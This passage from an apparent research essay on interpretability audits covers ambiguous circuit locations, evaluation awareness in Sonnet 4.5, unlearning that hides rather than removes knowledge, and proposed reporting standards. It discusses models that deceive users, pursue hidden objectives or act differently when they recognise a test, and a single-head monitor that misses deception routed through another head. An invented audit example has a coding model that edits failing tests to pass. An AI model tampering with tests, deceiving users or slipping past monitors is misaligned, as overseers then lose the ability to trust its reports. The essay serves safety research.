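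The auditor's observations were accurate, and inhibiting route A changed the behavior. But the auditor wrongly assumed that removing one route to recognition removed recognition altogether. A random control wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it tests only whether the effect is specific to route A.

Anthropic's researchers found that inhibiting features linked to evaluation awareness had small and inconsistent effects on Sonnet 4.5. They take this as a positive sign that the model is fairly aligned and that its good behavior doesn't come only from evaluation awareness. This follows only if inhibition removed most of that awareness. Showing that the model mentions testing less often is not enough, because, as Anthropic itself suggests, some features may relate to talking about tests and others to recognizing them.

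The comparison with an earlier version of the model has the same problem. In that version, inhibiting almost any of the directions stopped all mention of testing, and misbehavior rose more than in the final version. Anthropic infers that later training also improved the model in ways unrelated to evaluation awareness, which may well be right. But inhibiting one direction would also have had less effect on the final version if later training had given the model more ways to recognize tests. Anthropic did find that the model's internal recognition of tests became more salient during training.

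The finding that suppressing these directions can make Sonnet 4.5 behave worse holds whether or not there is a second route, but the reassurance that much of its good behavior would remain without any awareness of a test depends on whether there is one. None of this is evidence that the model behaves badly when it is unaware of a test. Anthropic says it needs more realistic tests, which address that question without requiring anyone to find every route.

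Methods for removing dangerous knowledge can fail in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. These models score lower on questions about the material, but most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A low score is therefore not enough for a safety case that requires the knowledge to be gone, because another prompt or further training might make it accessible again.

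### Locating facts and editing them

The gap between locating something and changing it appeared in earlier work on factual knowledge. Researchers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that restores clean activations in a run with a noisy input, to find the layers that store a fact, then edited the MLP weights in those layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the tracing results did not show which layer was best to edit when replacing one fact with another. Edits also worked in layers where tracing did not locate the fact. Tracing results did relate to editing success in one variant of the task, but which layer was edited predicted success far better.

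Every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so an edited layer can add a new answer even if the old one came from elsewhere. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the layer stored it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that patching can cause the same confusion within a single layer. Subspace patching copies only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. A network with three neurons is enough to show the problem. Their activations and the output are

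$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third neuron. The output ignores the first neuron, and the second never varies.

We can also patch the direction that weights the first two neurons equally, replacing its value in a run with $x = 1$ with its value in a run with $x = 5$. The average of the two neurons is 0.5 in the first run and 2.5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1, or 5. The network would also output 5 for $x = 5$, so the direction appears to carry $x$ to the output, even though setting both neurons to zero would not change the network's normal output. The patch uses information from the first neuron, which has no influence on the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

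Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found examples in indirect object identification and factual recall. They also argue that it helps explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in unexpected layers. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that even intuitively correct explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples Makelov and colleagues found resulted from how they had trained and evaluated their directions.

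Both sides accept that the patch changes the output, so an audit that claims only this doesn't need to settle the dispute. An audit that claims the model normally uses a direction needs to show that the direction affects the model's behavior without intervention. For Sonnet 4.5, the relevant evidence for this second claim is the weak relationship between the features and ordinary misbehavior, not the larger effects of steering.

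More recent work suggests that there may be no single right place to edit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that models recall facts through several paths, and that an experimenter usually has to alter many neurons before the model answers incorrectly. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so one can understand how the model recalls a fact without finding one place that stores it.

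### Explanations that only have to work

Many uses of interpretability don't require a unique answer. Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic approach that Nanda and others argued for in 2025, in which researchers choose measurable tasks as proxies for an ultimate goal and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. On this view, a feature that helps auditors catch a dangerous model is useful even if another feature would have worked equally well.

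This is a strong argument when researchers can check the result directly. Suppose a feature leads an auditor to suspect that a model inserts security flaws into code for certain customers. The auditor can then ask the model for code on behalf of those customers and inspect it. If the flaws are there, the finding stands even if the feature was one of ten that could have led to it, or had nothing to do with the mechanism. The three teams in the hidden-objective study succeeded in this way. Shone and Dunlap likewise report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviors in models given additional training, and that neurons steer behavior about as well as trained methods.

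Descriptions of single neurons can also be useful without being complete. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model. Another model used a description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easier test than distinguishing between closely related passages. Replacing an ablated neuron's activations with the predicted ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage. These results show that a description can be useful for prediction, but they don't show that the neuron is the only one with its function.

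The pragmatic approach can also justify a safeguard. If adding a direction makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and the model keeps refusing them under extensive testing, the developer can use the direction without knowing whether the model has other refusal mechanisms. But the developer can't infer how the safeguard will perform against an attack unlike any in the tests.

### Claims about untested inputs

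Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. They cite classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features that failed on new kinds of data, and edited facts that reverted when someone rephrased the question. Drori's pronoun circuits are another example, since many of them failed when both people had the same gender.

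A monitor that watches only one of two heads has the same weakness if either head can cause the behavior. Suppose heads $a$ and $b$ can each make a model deceive a user, and both are active in every deceptive test case. A monitor on either head catches every case. If further training weakens $a$ while $b$ continues to cause deception, the monitor on $a$ misses it. Its perfect test score did not rule out this failure, because no deceptive test case had $b$ active without $a$.

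However, such a claim doesn't need a unique explanation if every explanation still consistent with the evidence makes the same prediction about the new case. If heads $a$ and $b$ always switch on together and write the same vector, circuits {a} and {b} give the same output on every input as long as the model stays the same. An auditor can predict that output without choosing between the circuits, just as one can know $x_1 + x_2$ without knowing either value. The choice matters once someone changes the model or relies on one of the heads.

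Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that how precisely a representation must be recovered depends on its use. Classifying inputs requires only that a straight boundary still separate the classes in the recovered representation. Steering may need only the right group of dimensions, even if related concepts are mixed within it. Editing one piece of knowledge requires separating the individual elements, so evidence that is adequate for a monitor can be too weak to support an edit.

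Claims that a mechanism is absent are the hardest to support, because they require ruling out every place it could be. The search also gets larger as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons. The largest needed only 21.5%, but that was about twenty times as many neurons in total.

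An auditor can still make such a claim with a stated probability if someone has measured how often the search finds mechanisms that exist. If 10% of comparable models have a hidden objective, and the search finds 75% of these objectives without false alarms, finding nothing lowers the probability of a hidden objective from 10% to about 2.7%. Marks and colleagues took a step toward measuring that detection rate, but they used only one planted objective. An objective that arose by accident, or one that the model can pursue by several routes, might be harder to find. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to catch the serious failures that behavioral tests miss.

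## How a safety audit should report an ambiguous location

Safety auditors have no agreed way to report that several locations fit their evidence equally well. Barez and colleagues call for standard protocols and reporting practices across interpretability, and other researchers have proposed more specific rules that an audit could combine.

### Stating the question and its assumptions

Whether a location is ambiguous depends on the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore asks authors to specify three things: the queries their explanation should answer, the explanations they would accept, and how they measure error. For a circuit, the queries might be the effects of ablating everything outside it on a set of prompts. The acceptable explanations might be subgraphs with at most 50 edges, and the error might be the difference in logits. If several explanations do equally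 well, authors should report all of them instead of picking one. They should also report the best explanation's error and run the same analysis on randomized networks.

Authors may choose any question, as long as they tell readers what they chose. For example, someone who considered only ten candidate circuits should present that limit as an assumption, not a finding.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a similar rule. A paper that makes a causal claim should state the claim in the abstract and name the strategy that supports it. It should then list its assumptions in a numbered section, explain what evidence would count against each, and discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a parallel circuit that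 is normally dormant.

None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined had such a section, though six discussed their assumptions in part. A larger audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found one. Lin and Liu also write, unfairly, that the original IOI paper never engaged with parallel pathways. That paper identified the backup heads and introduced a test for missing components.

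### Measuring how much the answer varies

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples, then reporting the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits and how much the circuits' error varies. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two 30-edge circuits must share at least 27 edges to reach that level. The circuits in their own experiments averaged only 0.56 across all models and tasks. They also ask researchers to try other settings, disclose any result that appears only under particular settings, and vary the strength of the intervention.

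Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, proposes a pass/fail test for how much a circuit description depends on the analyst's settings. Suppose a company describes a circuit in the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. Mahale asks how often other competent analysts, using the same tool with different defensible settings, would have written the same description. At a tolerance of 20%, the description passes if at least 80% of the settings produce the most common description.

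Mahale varied seven choices, including the metric and the ablation, for the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small. The same code then turned each of the 7,561 resulting circuits into a short description of its size and the layers where most of it lies. The most common description, covering 41% of the circuits, placed the behavior in early layers, while the next, covering 28%, placed it in late layers. Two randomly chosen circuits had different descriptions 73% of the time. Holding the metric fixed, which was the most influential choice, lowered this only to 59%.

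These figures probably overstate the disagreement among circuits that work. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest ones were right on about 51% of prompts, barely better than guessing between two names. All circuits of 5,000 edges led to the same description, but so did random circuits of that size, because circuits that large touch every component. An audit that uses Mahale's method should first discard circuits that don't reproduce the behavior.

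Mahale also argues that the circuits are not interchangeable, because whether one circuit got a prompt right was almost unrelated to whether another did. This is weak evidence against the interchangeable circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found in a copying task. Circuits that are close to guessing will get different prompts right by chance, and circuits that are right 95% of the time can differ only on the few prompts they get wrong.

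Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing whether circuits are interchangeable by running each one on the inputs used to find the others. They also recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. In their experiments, 57 to 82% of the edges common to all five input conditions appeared in all three repetitions, compared with about 1% of the edges found in only one condition. Keeping the edges found in most runs raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Repetition can help an auditor decide which edges to name, but majority rule may discard interchangeable parts that the behavior needs.

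### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance calls for developers to account for uncertainty, but doesn't specifically address uncertainty about which components produce a behavior. The most relevant text, the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), calls for evaluations that measure what they are supposed to measure, hold outside the test setting, and give the same result when repeated. It also calls for developers to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their risk assessments. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices for meeting the same standards of validity and reproducibility, mainly in benchmarks and in studies of how much a model helps people with a task.

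An audit that names one of several equally good circuits as the cause arguably fails the first standard, since its measurements don't support that conclusion. But under the standards, the auditor decides whether to look for other circuits. Outside auditors could look for them with the access the code describes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes this as adequate access, for example to activations and gradients, which attribution patching uses.

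The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU AI Act. Developers may show compliance in other ways. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can start enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, for instance by requesting information or access to models.

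Mahale notes that the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems require documentation of "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". A company could describe that logic without mentioning circuits, so Mahale's test matters only if the company offers a circuit as evidence. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, has published best practices for automated evaluations, but they mostly cover how to test what models can do, not how to locate the source of a behavior within a model.

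### Eight entries for an audit report

An auditor could combine the researchers' proposals in a report with eight entries:

1. *The exact claim.* This should be the weakest claim that supports the audit's conclusion, because stronger claims about location need much more evidence.
2. *The inputs, metric and ablation.* Each can change which circuit is correct. The entry should also specify whether the scores keep only the selected edges or every edge leaving the selected components.
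3. *The rule that selected this circuit*, such as the fewest edges, and how it breaks ties. Without this, readers may mistake the auditor's preference for a fact about the model.
4. *The search for alternatives*, including the number of searches and the number of circuits found. Finding no alternative in 50 varied searches is better evidence than finding none in one.
5. *The parts that appear in all, some or none of the circuits.* Like the averages that Backus and Gilbert reported, the shared parts are a result that doesn't depend on choosing one solution.
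6. *Stability* under new samples and other settings, next to the overlap expected by chance.
7. *Effects on held-out inputs.* The auditor should remove the competing parts separately and together, and also remove random parts as a control.
8. *What the audit did not test.*

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from neuroscience that supports the seventh entry. While a mouse prepares a movement, a motor area in each half of its brain maintains activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. The comparison suggested that the two sides are partly redundant and that either can restore the other, which silencing only one side could not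 have shown.

Hu and colleagues also distinguish a component's effect from its role. Temporarily silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, yet birds with permanent damage to the region recover. The immediate effect therefore partly reflects how the rest of the brain reacts to the disruption. An auditor who ablates an attention head and sees a behavior disappear should not assume that the head's function is to produce that behavior.

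### An invented audit finding

The model, heads and numbers in this example are invented. A coding model sometimes edits a failing test instead of fixing the code. It does so on 40% of tasks designed to tempt it. An auditor finds three attention heads whose ablation greatly reduces this tampering and drafts the sentence "Heads 14.3, 17.8 and 19.2 cause the model to tamper with tests." The completed report looks like this:

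| Entry | Invented finding |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ablating heads 14.3, 17.8 and 19.2 together makes tampering less frequent |
| Inputs, metric and ablation | 600 Python tasks with a failing test, of which 200 are held out; share of tasks on which the model edits the test; each ablated head gets its activation from a task whose tests pass |
| Selection rule | Fewest heads that at least halve the tampering rate; if sets tie, the one with the largest drop |
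| Search for alternatives | 30 further searches with a penalty on heads already found; four other three-head sets qualified |
| Recurrence | Of 1,024 heads, one is in all five sets, three are in two or three sets, three are in one set, and 1,017 are in none |
| Stability | Average Jaccard index of 0.70 over 100 bootstrap samples, compared with 0.002 for random sets; with average activations as the replacement, the search returned a set that shares only head 14.3 with the reported one |
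| Held-out effects | Tampering falls from 40% to 14% (95% interval for the drop: 20 to 32 points); to 13–17% with the other four sets; to 39% with random heads from the same layers; to 5% with all seven heads |
| Not tested | Other programming languages, MLP blocks, later versions of the model, sets of more than three heads other than the full seven |

The search returned the reported set on 60 of the 100 bootstrap samples. On 25 samples it returned a set with a different head in place of 19.2, and on the other 15 a set with a different head in place of 17.8. Each of these two sets shares two heads with the reported one, an index of 0.5, but they share only head 14.3 with each other, an index of 0.2. The bootstrap figure of 0.70 is the average index over all pairs of samples.

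The auditor also ablates parts of the reported set on the held-out tasks. Ablating head 14.3 alone lowers the tampering rate by 13 points, and ablating only the other two heads lowers it by 6. Ablating all three lowers it by 26 points, more than the 19 points from adding the two separate effects, so the heads seem to partly compensate for each other.

The draft sentence is therefore too strong. The evidence supports this one: "On Python tasks like those tested, ablating heads 14.3, 17.8 and 19.2 reduced tampering from 40% to 14%. At least four other sets of three heads had a similar effect, and all five sets include head 14.3." The new sentence gives the developer a reason to study head 14.3 first. It doesn't suggest that removing three heads would make the model safe, and even removing all seven leaves some tampering.

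It also leaves open what head 14.3 does. The head might detect that a test has failed, or it might help the model choose between editing the test and fixing the code. If it detects failures, ablating it should also make the model worse at reporting which tests failed. If it only affects the choice, those reports should stay accurate. Hu and colleagues recommend experiments like this, where different accounts of a component predict different results.

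### The cost on large models

Most of these checks take little compute, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, because they require no retraining and researchers can resample activations they have already saved. When a search takes too much compute to repeat 100 times on a large model, twenty randomized networks are enough for a significance test at the 5% level. If the real network beats all twenty, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

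Bootstrapping works well for methods that score every edge on each prompt, because each new sample only requires averaging the saved scores again. ACDC has to repeat the whole search for each sample. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, including the runs that set the pruning thresholds. At about 10 GPU-hours per circuit, 100 bootstrap samples would take around 1,000 GPU-hours for a single finding in a small model.

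Switching to a method that needs less compute may not help, because resampling could then measure the stability of a circuit that doesn't work. In the same study, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's had an accuracy of only 2 to 15% in the four larger models. They needed two to five times as many edges to reach about half of the full model's accuracy.

An auditor with a limited budget can run fewer repetitions and report how many were run. It often makes sense to use the rest of the budget to remove the few suspected components separately and together, which tests the claim more directly than overlap does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework, and an auditor could likewise skip most of the report's entries for a feature that served only as a lead.

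### Arbitrary thresholds and rigid methods

No theory supports 0.8 as the right minimum for the Jaccard index, and Méloux and colleagues say that choosing a threshold needs wider discussion. Two 20-edge circuits pass if each has two edges the other lacks, which gives an index of 18/22, or 0.82, but fail if each has three, which gives 17/23, or 0.74. That difference may not matter if the third edge has almost no effect. In the invented audit, the index of 0.70 is below the minimum even though head 14.3 is in the set every time. Méloux and colleagues suggest that giving important edges more weight might reveal a stable core of this kind.

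Mahale's pass mark has a similar weakness, because the result depends on which settings the auditor counts. If 6 of 10 settings lead to the same description, its share is 60%. Adding ten near-copies of one of those six raises the share to 80% (16 of 20), enough to pass at the 20% tolerance. Mahale's protocol requires auditors to list their settings with a citation for each, which makes such padding easier to notice but doesn't prevent it.

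An audit should report the number itself, not just whether it passed. If a decision depends on a threshold, the auditor should set it before seeing the results and base it on the consequences of being wrong.

A high overlap can also come from the method instead of the model. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They then compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads in an ordinary model with those in a sparse one. The average Jaccard index was 0.666, but many heads had equal scores, and the selection rule broke ties by list order. When Sheng and Fu chose among the tied heads at random, the index fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were the same.

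They also repeated a search on a single model and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections. The index was 0.78 to 0.80, close to the proposed minimum for stability, but random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77. At an index of 0.76, two lists of ten share between eight and nine entries, about as many as two random picks of ten from a pool of twelve. The high overlap was therefore little evidence that the search had found something stable.

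Sheng and Fu want studies to report their scoring and tie-breaking rules, a random baseline, the type of graph, and the level at which they compare circuits. Auditors should also randomize anything arbitrary in the search, such as the order in which it tests components, because a fixed order can hide interchangeable heads. They should do this for searches with a certificate of stability too.

### Alternatives that the search misses

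The entry on alternatives can give false reassurance, because a failed search doesn't show that no alternative exists. Suppose each of 30 independent searches has a 10% chance of finding a particular rival circuit. The chance that all 30 miss it is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. If each search has only a 1% chance, they all miss it about 74% of the time. An auditor rarely knows which case applies. Searches that use the same method also aren't independent, since they may all miss the same kind of circuit.

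Auditors can estimate the chance that a search would find a second circuit by running it on networks with two planted circuits and counting how often it finds both. The estimate will be too optimistic if second circuits in real models are harder to find than planted ones, but it is better than none. Auditors can also vary the method, such as by combining a penalized search with exhaustive tests of a small group of components, as Yavuz did with groups of 12 neurons. Either way, the report should say "30 searches found no other circuit" rather than "there is no other circuit".

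Auditors may also fill in such entries with standard phrases. Lin and Liu expect this and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor, and they propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results. The entry on alternatives is harder to fake if the auditor publishes the circuits and the search code, because someone else can then continue the search. If they find another circuit, the auditor can add it to the report without changing any claim that didn't depend on there being only one.
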